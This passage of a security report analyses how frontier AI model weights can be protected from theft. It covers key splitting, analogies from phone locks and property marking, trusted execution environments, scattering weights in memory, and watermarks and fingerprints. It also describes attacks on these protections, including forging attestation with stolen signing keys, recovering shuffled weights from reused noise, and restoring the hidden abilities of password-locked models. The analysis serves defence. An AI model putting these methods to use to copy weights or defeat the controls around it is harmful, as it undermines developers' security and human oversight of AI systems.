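| Arrangement | Chance of getting everything | Gain if a copy is worth $500m | Gain if a copy is worth $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
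| One site | 20% | $55m | $865m |
| Three independent sites, any two enough | 10.4% | $12m | $433m |
| Three independent sites, all necessary | 0.8% | −$31m | $1m |
| Three sites with a shared flaw | 5.4% | −$11m | $207m |
| Three sites with one administrator | 10.1% | $11m | $421m |

Three independent sites would deter the first thief and leave even the state with almost nothing to gain. If the sites share an administrator, the first thief still expects a profit. Requiring only two of the three shares also raises the risk of theft, but it protects the owner against losing a site. Requiring three shares out of five could protect against both theft and loss. The table leaves out the cost of the extra break-ins, so it probably understates the benefit of splitting. But a thief who fails at one site can keep trying, unless the owner notices or changes the shares.

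The sites are independent only if no single person can access enough of them to put the pieces together, and if they use different login systems and, where possible, different software. Splitting the key to a backup does not protect the complete model in the data centers that run it.

Sharing the key is therefore most useful for models that nobody is running, such as backups, retired models and finished models not yet in service. It costs very little and can force a thief to break into two or three places instead of one. Developers have no comparable protection for a model in daily use, because multiparty computation is far too slow and the faster schemes have not been tested on anything close to a frontier model.

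## Making stolen goods less rewarding: evidence from phones, marked property and shops

Encrypting a model is meant to leave a thief with a file that won't run. Owners have tried the same approach with other goods, and the results give some idea of whether it deters thieves. The closest comparison is a locked phone, which is physically intact but won't work without a password the thief doesn't have.

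### Apple's Activation Lock

In September 2013 Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone. After a theft, the owner can disable the phone remotely, and nobody can set it up again without the owner's Apple ID and password. At first owners had to turn the lock on themselves, but a year later Apple turned it on by default on the iPhone 6.

The early results of smartphone kill switches looked excellent. AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) cites officials who reported that iPhone robberies fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in 2014. In London, reports of smartphones stolen from people fell by 40% that year, and the monthly average had halved since September 2013. New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, called the timing "no coincidence".

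Thieves also seemed to notice which phones had the lock. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported early figures from New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, showing that robberies of Apple products fell while thefts of Samsung products rose. Schneiderman concluded that criminals had learned to target devices without a lock.

These figures are weak evidence that the lock caused the fall. There was no control group, and robberies of all phones also fell, by 27% in San Francisco and 16% in New York. Those totals include iPhones, and the officials didn't report what share of the stolen phones were iPhones, so the change for other brands is unknown. If half of San Francisco's phone robberies had involved iPhones, robberies of other phones would have fallen by 14%. If three-quarters had, they would have risen by 12%. The figures therefore fit either a general decline in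 robbery or a shift to other brands.

The officials also had a stake in the result. Schneiderman, San Francisco's district attorney George Gascón and London's mayor Boris Johnson led a campaign, launched in June 2013, to press manufacturers to adopt such locks. Still, iPhone robberies fell faster than phone robberies overall in both American cities, so the lock probably had some effect.

### How stolen phones kept their value in London

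The fall in London did not last. According to Johnson's figures, the monthly average halved and there were 20,000 fewer victims a year, which implies that about 20,000 remained. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, counted 81,439 phone thefts and robberies. The two counts may not cover the same offenses, but thieves clearly still found phones worth stealing a decade after the lock arrived.

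Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, had warned that locks might fail for the same reasons as an older measure, blacklisting. Every phone has a 15-digit identity number, and networks can refuse to connect any phone whose number is on a shared list of stolen ones. In theory, this makes a stolen phone useless everywhere. An international list had existed since 1996, but a 2012 industry report found that all networks used it in only eight countries, so thieves could sell the phones elsewhere.

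They could also give a stolen phone the number of a legitimate one. Britain banned this in 2002, yet a study Farrell cites estimated that at least 5% of phones in use there had a changed number. Firms that bought used phones by mail often made few checks. Farrell thought phone companies had little reason to fix these problems, since the victim of a theft usually buys another phone.

Farrell worried that the newer locks were reversible. Proposed American laws required this so that owners could use recovered phones again. But if an owner can unlock a phone, a thief can try to trick or force the owner into doing it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) describes criminals who pose as trusted organizations to get victims' passwords, and some who use threats. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also blamed middlemen who unlock stolen phones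 or break them up for parts.

Many of the phones go abroad. In December 2024, a box of about a thousand iPhones, almost all of them stolen, turned up at a warehouse near Heathrow Airport on its way to Hong Kong. The Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation* describes how detectives traced the box to a network that had sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025. The police believe this was around 40% of all phones stolen in London during that period. However, 40,000 is only about a quarter of the total for the two full years, so the network was probably active for just part of that time.

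The network paid street thieves up to £300 per phone, and some phones later sold for as much as $5,000 in China. Dawn's *How London police are battling rampant phone theft* (2026) reports that £100 to £200 is a more typical payment and that buyers abroad often have the phones working again within days.

An invented example shows how theft can be profitable even when most stolen phones stay locked. Suppose an exporter can sell an unlocked phone for £600 and the parts of a locked one for £100. If the exporter can unlock one phone in three, the average stolen phone is worth £267, so the exporter can pay a teenager £150 for it and still make a profit. If the exporter can unlock only one in 20, the average drops to £125, which is still enough to pay the thief something. If the parts are also worthless, the average drops to £30, and the trade probably stops.

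Phone thefts in London fell by 12% in 2025, to 71,867, while the Metropolitan Police used drones, facial recognition and fast electric bikes to catch thieves. In June 2026 the force announced that it had begun sharing the identity numbers of stolen phones with Apple, and that Apple had changed its security worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse. The force's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* says "a significant number" of stolen phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated, but gives no figure.

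From January to August 2026, thefts were 19% lower than in the same months of 2025. It is too early to credit Apple's change for this. Policing intensified at the same time, especially in Westminster, where thefts fell by almost half. The fall also doesn't seem to have sped up after the announcement. Thefts were down about 21% from January to May and, judging from the two sets of police figures, about 16% from June to August. But exporters may need more than three months to discover that they can no longer sell the phones and to start paying thieves less.

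### Marked televisions and stickers on the door

Marking property is an older way to reduce the reward for theft. If a television is marked with its owner's postcode, a burglar should find it harder to sell, and the police can return it. Watermarks in AI models use a similar idea.

In *Property Marking*, Laycock (1985) studied a scheme in three villages in a South Wales valley with 2,234 homes. In November 1983, police officers went door to door handing out free marking pens and stickers to show that the household had marked its property. Residents of 72% of homes put up a sticker. Laycock compared burglaries in the year before the launch with those in the year after.

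| Homes | Number | Burglaries before | Burglaries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a sticker | 1,614 | 91 | 35 |
| Without a sticker | 620 | 37 | 39 |

Households chose whether to join, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. But their burglary rates before the scheme were similar, at 5.6 and 6.0 per 100 homes. Burglars also did not simply move on to the homes without stickers.

The marks probably explain little of the fall. The police returned no goods because of them, and participants had marked only four of the stolen items: two televisions and two hi-fi units. On the estate with the most burglaries, thefts of cash from prepaid gas and electricity meters fell from 30 to 9 among participants, though nobody had marked the cash. Laycock suspected that some householders had been emptying their own meters and could no longer easily blame a burglar. The stickers may have reduced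 other thefts by warning burglars that residents were alert, which would have raised the apparent risk rather than lowered the reward.

Marking may have mattered more in the two villages with less burglary. There, thefts of markable goods fell from ten to zero among participants, while other burglaries hardly changed. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

Publicity was a large part of the scheme. The chief constable wrote to every home, local television covered the launch, and officers called at almost every home, probably including those of some burglars. The *Summary Table of Previous Publicity Efforts*, from the POP Center, an American center for research on policing, lists a later campaign in which local media advertised the scheme's success for about a month, and rates that campaign as effective too. The same table includes a study of 21 English burglary schemes, which found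 that the most effective publicity came before the measures it advertised.

The American programs, known as Operation Identification, had weaker results. Laycock summarizes a 1975 national review, which found that burglaries of participants fell by 33% in Seattle and 25% in St. Louis after they joined. But burglary did not fall citywide. Marked goods were not noticeably harder to sell, and there was no sign that police caught more burglars or returned more property. Few households took part. In a Swedish project, where participation never passed 30%, burglary did not fall even for those who joined.

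Two randomized trials in Denmark provide better evidence, because they assigned households at random. The first covered about 6,600 houses in Aarhus that burglars had broken into in recent years. Half were offered a free kit with an invisible marking liquid and stickers. Over the next 15 and a half months, burglars broke into 4.7% of the houses offered a kit and 6.2% of the others, according to the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2018). But households that turned down the kit or didn't display the stickers also had fewer burglaries than those not offered one. The ministry thought the offer might simply have reminded people to take precautions, and recommended another trial.

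*Does Chemical Property Marking Deter Burglary?* (Kyvsgaard, Ribe and Sorensen, 2022) reports that trial, which involved 12,000 previously burgled households in North Zealand. This time the group with the offer did not have a markedly lower risk of burglary. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2022) describes a short-lived and fairly uncertain effect. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of an American database of policing research, rates the trial as very rigorous and records no evidence of an effect.

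A mark lowers the reward only if buyers look for it and refuse marked goods. The American review suggests they rarely did. Phone locks depend less on buyers' honesty, because even a buyer who doesn't care where a phone came from wants it to work.

### Ink in the clothes

An ink tag is a small plastic device containing a vial of ink, which breaks and stains the garment if a thief forces the tag off. Shop staff remove it with a special tool, and the tag carries a warning about the ink. DiLonardo and Clarke (1996), in *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting*, compare the tags to hotel coat hangers that guests can easily take but can't use at home, because they only fit the loops on the hotel's own rail.

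DiLonardo and Clarke measured shortage, the value of missing stock, at a chain of more than 1,000 American women's clothing stores. Fourteen new stores that opened with ink tags had a shortage of 1.49% of sales, compared with 1.74% for the whole chain. Four other stores had high losses despite using electronic tags, which sound an alarm at the door. A year after these stores switched to ink tags, their shortage had fallen from 4.5% of sales to 2.4%.

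The second result is more impressive, but it comes from only four stores. The chain had picked them because their losses were unusually high, and unusually high losses often fall somewhat without any intervention. The shortage figures also include staff theft and bookkeeping errors. After five years there were signs that the tags had become slightly less effective, possibly because shoplifters had learned to defeat them. Shoplifters in Europe had already defeated an earlier version.

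*A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* (Sidebottom, Thornton and colleagues, 2017) found only this study that measured the effect of ink tags. The review covers 50 studies of shop tags, but only eight measured whether the tags worked, and seven of those concerned electronic tags. Five of the eight had positive results. The most careful of the eight tested concealed electronic tags on personal grooming products and found no significant difference in losses. The College of Policing's evidence summary, *Retail tagging*, concludes that tags have had no statistically significant effect on theft overall.

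More noticeable tags prevented losses better than less noticeable ones. When one clothing chain replaced hard plastic tags with less noticeable soft ones, losses rose by 251% in those stores, compared with 33% in the others. In another trial, a red tag reduced losses by 42%, while losses rose sharply with the same tag in beige. Electronic tags deter thieves mainly through the risk of getting caught, so these trials are better evidence for visible warnings than for spoiling the goods.

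Shops also accept some theft in return for higher sales. One British retailer replaced bulky locked CD cases with soft tags, and its losses more than doubled. But CD sales rose by about 25%, compared with 6% in other stores, so the retailer considered the change a success. AI developers face a similar choice when a protection makes their models slower or harder to use. But a developer can lose its best model in a single theft, unlike a shop that loses CDs one at a time.

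### When a lower reward deters thieves

To be deterred, thieves have to expect that the goods will almost certainly lose their value. London's trade in stolen phones survived because some phones could be made to work again and the rest could be sold for parts. Owners of model weights need even greater certainty, because a thief has to unlock each phone separately but can copy a model endlessly after unlocking it once. Strong encryption can provide that certainty as long as the key stays secret, whereas a thief may be able to repair a model that is only damaged or incomplete.

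Protection also deters thieves only if they know about it before they steal. Visible tags and well-publicized schemes did better, whereas a thief who snatches a phone while riding past on a bike can hardly check its settings. A developer can announce that it encrypts its weights, and let outside experts test the system, without revealing the keys. Organized hackers would probably learn of this while planning, but an employee might still take the file, hoping to get the key later.

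Stolen goods have to lose their value wherever the thief sells or uses them. Blacklisting didn't achieve this, because a phone barred in Britain could still connect in many other countries. Encryption works the same everywhere, but a watermark matters only where buyers, courts or governments act on it, and a state that runs a stolen model in its own closed facility doesn't need a buyer.

The parts of a stolen item should be worth little on their own. In London, middlemen could still make money from some stolen phones by breaking them up for parts. An encrypted weights file has no useful parts without the key, but an unencrypted fragment may help a rival that can afford to train the rest. A break-in can also yield code and research notes, which keep their value even if the weights are useless.

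Finally, the protection has to cover nearly all the goods. The Welsh scheme reached 72% of homes without pushing burglary onto unmarked ones, while the American programs left so many homes unmarked that citywide burglary didn't fall. There are only a few frontier developers, so covering nearly all of them is more realistic than covering every house in a city. But 72% would not be enough for weights, because one unprotected copy can supply every thief.

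## Encrypting weights and tying them to particular hardware

A developer can encrypt a weights file so that nobody can read it without the key. But chips can't run an encrypted model at a useful speed, so the developer has to decrypt the weights somewhere, and they are only as secure as that place.

### From the stored file to the running model

The usual way to encrypt a large file is with AES-256, which uses the same 256-bit key to encrypt and decrypt it. A billion computers each trying a trillion keys a second would take more than 10^48 years to try all of the about 10^77 possible keys. A thief who has only the encrypted file therefore has to get the key some other way.

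A trusted execution environment lets the owner send that key to a machine without having to trust the people who run the machine. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operator's own software never gets. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a setup that extends this protection from an Intel processor to the Nvidia AI chips attached to it. Combined with an encrypted file and a key server, it works like this:

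| Step | What happens | Where plain weights exist |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The owner encrypts the file and deletes the plain version | On the machine that does the encrypting, until the deletion |
| Start-up | A server starts in protected mode, and its processor calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the software it loads | Nowhere on this server |
| Attestation | The processor and the AI chips sign reports about themselves and the software, using keys that trace back to their manufacturers | Nowhere on this server |
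| Key release | The key server checks the signatures and the hash, then sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment | Nowhere on this server |
| Decryption | The protected environment decrypts the weights | Inside the processor, which encrypts whatever it writes to memory |
| Loading | The processor sends the weights to the AI chips over an encrypted link | Inside the processor and the AI chips |
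| Inference | The AI chips multiply by the weights to produce answers | In the AI chips, for as long as the model runs |

If an administrator adds a line to the serving program to copy the weights to a disk, the program's hash changes and the key server won't send the key. Each chip also has its own identity, so the owner can restrict the key to chips on a list. A thief who takes the encrypted file to another data center then can't run it, even on chips of the same type.

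Researchers disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the AI chips' memory too. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that Nvidia's chips control who can read this memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights at every use would take too long. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar accounts. Unencrypted weights would also be consistent with what Nvidia's engineers have written about the H100, whose memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor. An owner should assume that the weights are readable in the chips' memory.

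### A small cost on new chips

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 chips with the protection on and off.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One chip, software adapted to the protection | Under 1% |
| A model with 229 billion parameters on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| One chip, unadapted software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10% to 13% |

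The chips calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each command from the processor to an AI chip takes about 12 millionths of a second longer, and one common serving program sent about 185 commands for every step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The unadapted software in the table lost so much speed because it had to wait for each new token to come back over the encrypted link. Loading the model also takes longer. At the measured speeds, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take 52 seconds instead of about four, but this happens only when the model starts.

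Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the technology seems to cause little delay. They also measured a single server, so their figures exclude traffic between servers, which the largest models may need. Jain and his co-authors estimate a delay of 10% to 20%, based on earlier studies. Even so, a delay of a few percent is a small drawback when it protects a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it is negligible next to the 12,000-fold delay of calculating on encrypted numbers.

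Microsoft and Google both rent out Nvidia chips with this protection, which customers can use for weights. Google also announced in 2025 that companies could run its Gemini models in their own data centers on protected Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Without the protection, Google would be handing its weights to the customer's administrators. The same year, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference, which Anthropic presented as a way to protect both customers' data and weights. Apple and Meta use trusted execution environments for some AI features, but mainly to protect users' data. Leading developers have said little about whether their main public services protect weights this way. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference still runs without such protection.

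### Who can still reach the plain weights

Attestation identifies the running program to the key server but doesn't show whether the program has flaws. A hacker who takes over the approved program while it is running can read the weights just as the program does. An insider who can add a hash to the key server's list can get a malicious program approved. The owner should therefore require two people to approve any change to that list, and keep the approved program as small as possible so reviewers can check all of it.

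An attacker with physical access to the server may be able to defeat these protections. In 2025, academic teams in Europe and the United States demonstrated several attacks on the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The devices cost between about $50 and $1,000. In one attack, TEE.fail, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. A thief with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and a key server that accepted the forged report would send the thief the key to the weights. The researchers showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's chips.

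Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia pointed to physical security as a way to reduce the risk. These replies are reasonable for a developer that runs its own guarded data center, but less so for one that rents servers, since a main reason to buy the protection is that the developer doesn't trust the people who run the building. A list of approved chips also helps here, because a signing key from an unlisted machine is then useless.

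Hackers working remotely can't attach a device to a server, so most criminals are unlikely to use these attacks. A state could recruit a technician or tamper with equipment before delivery. The protection still makes theft harder for a state, because the state needs physical access to the hardware and can't steal the weights remotely.

If the weights are encrypted, the thief's expected payoff depends heavily on the chance of also getting the key. The thief in the earlier example has a 20% chance of getting the file, could use 90% of its value and faces $35 million in costs and risks. If a copy is worth $500 million to this thief, the attempt breaks even when the chance of also getting the key, once the file is stolen, is 39%. For a state that values the copy at $5 billion, the break-even chance is 4%.

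### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1960s with the nuclear weapons it had placed at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress who visited in 1960 found some of them on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, now known as permissive action links, for these weapons. To arm a locked weapon, a crew must enter a code that a higher authority holds elsewhere. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, and designers put the lock deep inside so that bypassing it means taking the weapon apart.

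Ukraine's experience shows that a country can hold weapons it cannot use. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow kept control of the codes. Some analysts thought Ukraine could have gained full control of the weapons in 12 to 18 months. It gave them up instead, and its lack of the codes was one of many reasons.

Encrypting a model works on the same principle as putting a lock on a weapon. Military commanders worried that a lock might keep them from using a weapon when they needed it, and a developer likewise can't restart an encrypted model if its key server fails. The developer therefore needs backups of the key, but each backup is another target. Splitting the key among several sites reduces that risk.

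A lock also works only if its code stays secret. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it cared more about launching quickly than about security. The Air Force has denied this. Developers face a similar temptation to leave the decryption key for model weights in a configuration file so that servers can restart without delay.

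An encrypted file can't limit how many wrong codes someone tries. A six-digit code is good enough for a weapon that disables itself after a few mistakes, but a thief can copy the file and keep guessing. A computer that tests a million codes a second would try every six-digit code in one second, so the file needs a key too long to guess. With such a key, encryption is stronger than a physical lock, because a skilled team with enough time can probably take a weapon apart but couldn't guess a 256-bit key in any realistic amount of time.

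Copying also makes a leaked key much worse. A weapon's owner can change a leaked code while they still have the weapon, but nobody can change the key to an encrypted file that a thief already has. One leaked key permanently opens every stolen copy of that file.

The most important difference is that a nuclear weapon stays locked for practically its whole life, while a model in daily use is unlocked around the clock, possibly on thousands of chips. A thief who can't get the key therefore still has many places to look for unencrypted weights. The comparison fits backups and unreleased models best.

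### Protecting only part of the calculation

Many devices have no AI chip with a trusted execution environment, and running a whole model on a protected ordinary processor is slow. Some developers therefore want to run only a small, sensitive part of the calculation in the protected area and leave the rest to an unprotected AI chip. SLIP, for example, keeps the most important part of each table of weights in the protected area. In tests with two small models, Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that splitting the calculation was nearly twice as fast as running everything on a protected Intel processor, although their system hides users' prompts, not weights.

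Other schemes shuffle the weights into a secret order, so that the copy on the AI chip is useless by itself. The protected area stores the order and rearranges the data to match. As in SLIP, it also disguises the data with random noise, but in these schemes the purpose is to stop someone watching the chip from working out the order.

Saini, Jiang and Liu broke a scheme of this kind in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026). Because fresh noise takes so much preparation, designers prepare only a few noise patterns in advance and mix them in new proportions each time. All the noise is therefore built from the same few patterns, and an observer who collects enough of it can separate it from the data and recover the secret order. This took about six minutes per layer for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the attack also scaled to models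 with 405 billion. It does not depend on any flaw in the protected hardware.

The Soviet Union made much the same mistake in the early 1940s, when the makers of its code pads printed some pages of random numbers twice and bound the duplicates into different pads. Each page was supposed to be used only once, but code clerks unknowingly used both copies. American codebreakers noticed and eventually read part of the messages, in a project known as Venona.

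SLIP should be safe from this attack if it uses new noise every time, but that requires the compute-intensive preparation. On recent Nvidia chips, protecting the whole model adds only a few percent overhead, so a frontier developer has little reason to risk partial shielding in its own data centers. Partial shielding remains relevant for customers' phones, cars and other devices.

### Encrypted files with their own rules

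Files in CryptoTensors, the encrypted format from the section on splitting, also contain the conditions for using the weights. The key server can check a machine's attestation report against those conditions before it releases the master key. The format protects weights in storage and during delivery, for example if someone downloads the file from the wrong account.

Encrypting the weights slows down loading but not text generation. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters took 112 seconds to load instead of eight, and then produced text at the same speed as before. Across six models, loading took between 6 and 20 times as long. Most of the extra time in their library went into copying data, so better software could probably reduce it. The encryption added less than 200 kilobytes to the largest file.

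The weights still need a trusted execution environment to protect them once they are decrypted. A user who controls the machine could bypass some of the conditions by altering the loading program that checks them. The file also leaves the names and sizes of the tables readable, so a thief could learn a lot about the architecture. Zhu and colleagues suggest that owners could save time by encrypting only the sensitive tables. This would be unwise for a frontier model, since a thief might keep the readable tables and train replacements for the rest.

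### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM, from June 2026, is meant to protect weights from thieves who can read a chip's memory or the traffic to it but have not broken into the server's software. Serving programs normally store a model in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief who copies the raw contents can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM divides the weights into two-megabyte pages and scatters them at random, while the serving program keeps a private index of their locations. It also fills the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

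Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM by trying to rebuild models from memory dumps. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. CloakLM's extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes to more than eight minutes, from 45 seconds. The model answered as quickly as before, though loading took about a second longer per gigabyte.

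The simulated thief had to try one arrangement of the pages after another until the model gave a known answer. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which have about 10^35 possible arrangements, so this predictably failed. But a thief who could tell from the numbers whether one page follows another would need at most 992 comparisons to put the 32 pages in order. It is unclear how easy it would be to make those comparisons with real weights, but the pages are not encrypted, and a thief has plenty of time to study them.

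Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the aim is to make theft more expensive, not to keep the weights secret. CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system and drivers are safe, so a hacker who gets into them can read the index. CloakLM is a poor substitute for a trusted execution environment, but it could be a useful addition to one because it makes the unencrypted weights in the AI chip's memory harder to use.

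### Models that need a password

A developer can also train a model to give poor answers unless it receives a secret password. This needs no special hardware and adds almost nothing to the running cost. A thief who tests the stolen copy only briefly might wrongly conclude that it isn't worth much.

However, the password hides the model's abilities without encrypting them, so a thief can still recover them from the weights. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) to test whether developers could uncover hidden abilities. A little further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password. A thief who knows what the model can do on the owner's website would also notice that the stolen copy performed worse.

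### Can a thief wait?

Spies sometimes steal encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. In December 2026 the NSA warned that adversaries were already doing this (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). This can be worthwhile because many state secrets stay valuable for years. The Venona messages were several years old when they helped identify Klaus Fuchs in 1949, but he was still working on nuclear research in Britain.

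Model weights lose their value much faster than diplomatic cables do. Someone who stole an encrypted copy of GPT-4 in 2023 and opened it at the end of 2026 would have a model worse than several free ones. Because weights stay useful for months rather than years, waiting makes sense only if the thief expects to get the key soon. An owner therefore needs encryption that holds for a few years, a much easier standard than diplomatic cables require.

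An old model is worth far less than a current frontier model, but it keeps some value. It may contain fragments of confidential training data, and a rival might learn something about how its owner trained it. An intelligence service might also search it for weaknesses if an army or a bank still uses it. These are reasons to keep protecting retired keys.

### What the December 2026 weaknesses might affect

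On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but did not name the algorithms. According to Johnson (2026), neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the findings weaken the affected methods or break them completely.

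Quantum computers probably don't threaten the encryption of the weights file itself. Both companies recommend moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It replaces public-key cryptography, which lets two machines agree on a secret or check a signature without already sharing a key, but it doesn't replace AES, the cipher used to encrypt the file.

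Outside experts also suspect that public-key methods are affected, though this is unconfirmed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their views. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that the two most common families, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target might be 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", but he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

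If the experts are right, two steps in releasing a key could be at risk: the encrypted connection between the key server and the machine, and the signature on the attestation report, which Intel's processors make with P-256. A thief who had recorded the connection and stolen the encrypted file could later recover the key and open the file. Someone able to forge the signature could pose as an approved machine, much as the researchers did with stolen signing keys in 2025. A forged signature works only while the key server still releases the key, but a recorded connection stays useful to the thief for as long as the model does.

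An owner can fairly easily protect the connection against quantum attacks by adding a post-quantum method to the existing one, so that a thief has to break both. This is safer than relying on the new method alone. Johnson notes that separate research by Anthropic found theoretical weaknesses in ML-KEM, the new standard for agreeing on keys, though not serious enough to stop using it. For a small number of very secure sites, staff could instead deliver a key in person, which avoids public-key methods.

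The signatures are harder to fix, because the signing method is partly built into the chips. The NSA warned that organizations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection might face "costly hardware replacement". Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. Until a developer's attestation hardware supports the new methods, its key server should check both the signature and that the request comes from a known machine over the owner's private network.

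## Watermarks and fingerprints that identify a stolen copy

An owner who can't stop a thief from running a stolen model may still be able to show where it came from. A watermark is a mark that the owner deliberately puts into the model's weights or behavior. A fingerprint is any trait that identifies a model, whether it arose in training or somebody added it. Researchers use the terms inconsistently, and many call added marks fingerprints too.

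Owners may want to know three things about a suspicious model, and each requires a different mark.

| Question | Mark it requires | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Is this our model? | One mark that all copies share | Suing a company that sells the model |
| Which copy is it? | A different mark for each server, site or customer | Finding the leak |
| When and where did someone take it? | A record of time and place that the owner renews | Checking who had access at the time |

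A mark that works for one purpose may fail for another. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing leaked models, treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving later changes to the model as separate capabilities.

The owner needs at least part of the stolen file to read a mark in the weights. A court might order a rival to hand it over, or the thief might post it online. An extortionist who sends a sample of the weights to prove possession could reveal which copy it came from, if the owner has marked that part of the file. Other marks appear in the model's answers, so the owner can check for them by asking it questions. This works for a copy behind a public website, but not for one that only the thief can use.

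### Small changes spread over many weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues described what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. The owner keeps a secret key, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each marked weight by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise.

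If the weights are 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 and the key row is +1, −1, −1, +1, the total is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the bit is 1. To store a 0 instead, the owner moves each weight by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the total. The weights become 0.25, −0.15, 0.55 and 0.05, and the total becomes −0.1.

Editing the weights after training made the model less accurate, so Uchida and colleagues added the mark during training. They penalized wrong bits in the mark, which pushed training toward weights that both performed the task and carried the mark. Their image-recognition network carried a 256-bit mark and misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% without the mark. They could still read the whole mark after removing 65% of the parameters.

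Brown and colleagues adapted this method to language models so that owners could investigate thefts. Their mark is a 128-bit record of when and where the owner made the copy. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits, so the owner can recover the record even if a few bits change. Their program spreads all the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, using changes that later training is unlikely to undo. Inserting the mark took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, once the model was in memory.

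The changes can be tiny because they add up. Suppose the owner spreads one bit over a million weights, typically about 1 in magnitude, by moving each weight up or down by 0.006 according to a random sign. To read the bit, the owner multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results. The million changes all count in the same direction and total 6,000, while the original weights mostly cancel out, typically leaving about plus or minus 1,000. The mark is six times as strong as this background, though nobody could spot it in a single weight.

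Brown and colleagues recovered the full record after training the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens. They report that fewer than 3% of the bits had changed before correction. A code of this size is guaranteed to correct errors in only about seven of its 511 bits, or 1.4%, so the record might not be recoverable if the error rate were close to 3%.

A thief might also change the weights much more than this test did. In the same paper, the researchers used a billion tokens to restore a heavily compressed model, more than 800 times as many as they used in the watermark test. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

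### Secret questions with unusual answers

Owners can also train a model to give particular answers to secret questions. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) mostly used ten prompts, made from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random fragments of text. The model had to answer all of them with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Other models would hardly ever do this by chance, but a thief might notice the prompts because ordinary users rarely type anything like them.

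In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) make fingerprints from ordinary English prompts and answers that are plausible but uncommon. For each prompt, they rank the possible next words by the probability the model gives them. They skip the most likely words, which together make up at least 80% of the probability, and choose one of the next three at random.

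In an invented example, the prompt is "On my toast I like to put". The model gives butter a probability of 50%, jam 20%, honey 12%, cheese 5%, marmalade 4% and avocado 3%. The first three add up to 82%, so the secret answer is one of the other three. The owner then trains the model until that answer is the most likely. Because the answer was already plausible, this does less damage to the rest of the model than training it to give a random answer.

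Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, could carry 24,576 of these prompt-and-answer pairs without a significant loss in general tests. When the pairs used English prompts and random answers, the loss was significant above 256 pairs. Each pair is less likely to survive further training when the model carries more of them. After further training on a public set of instructions, 77% of the pairs survived when the model had started with 1,024, but only a little over 60% survived when it had started with 8,192, which still left about 5,000.

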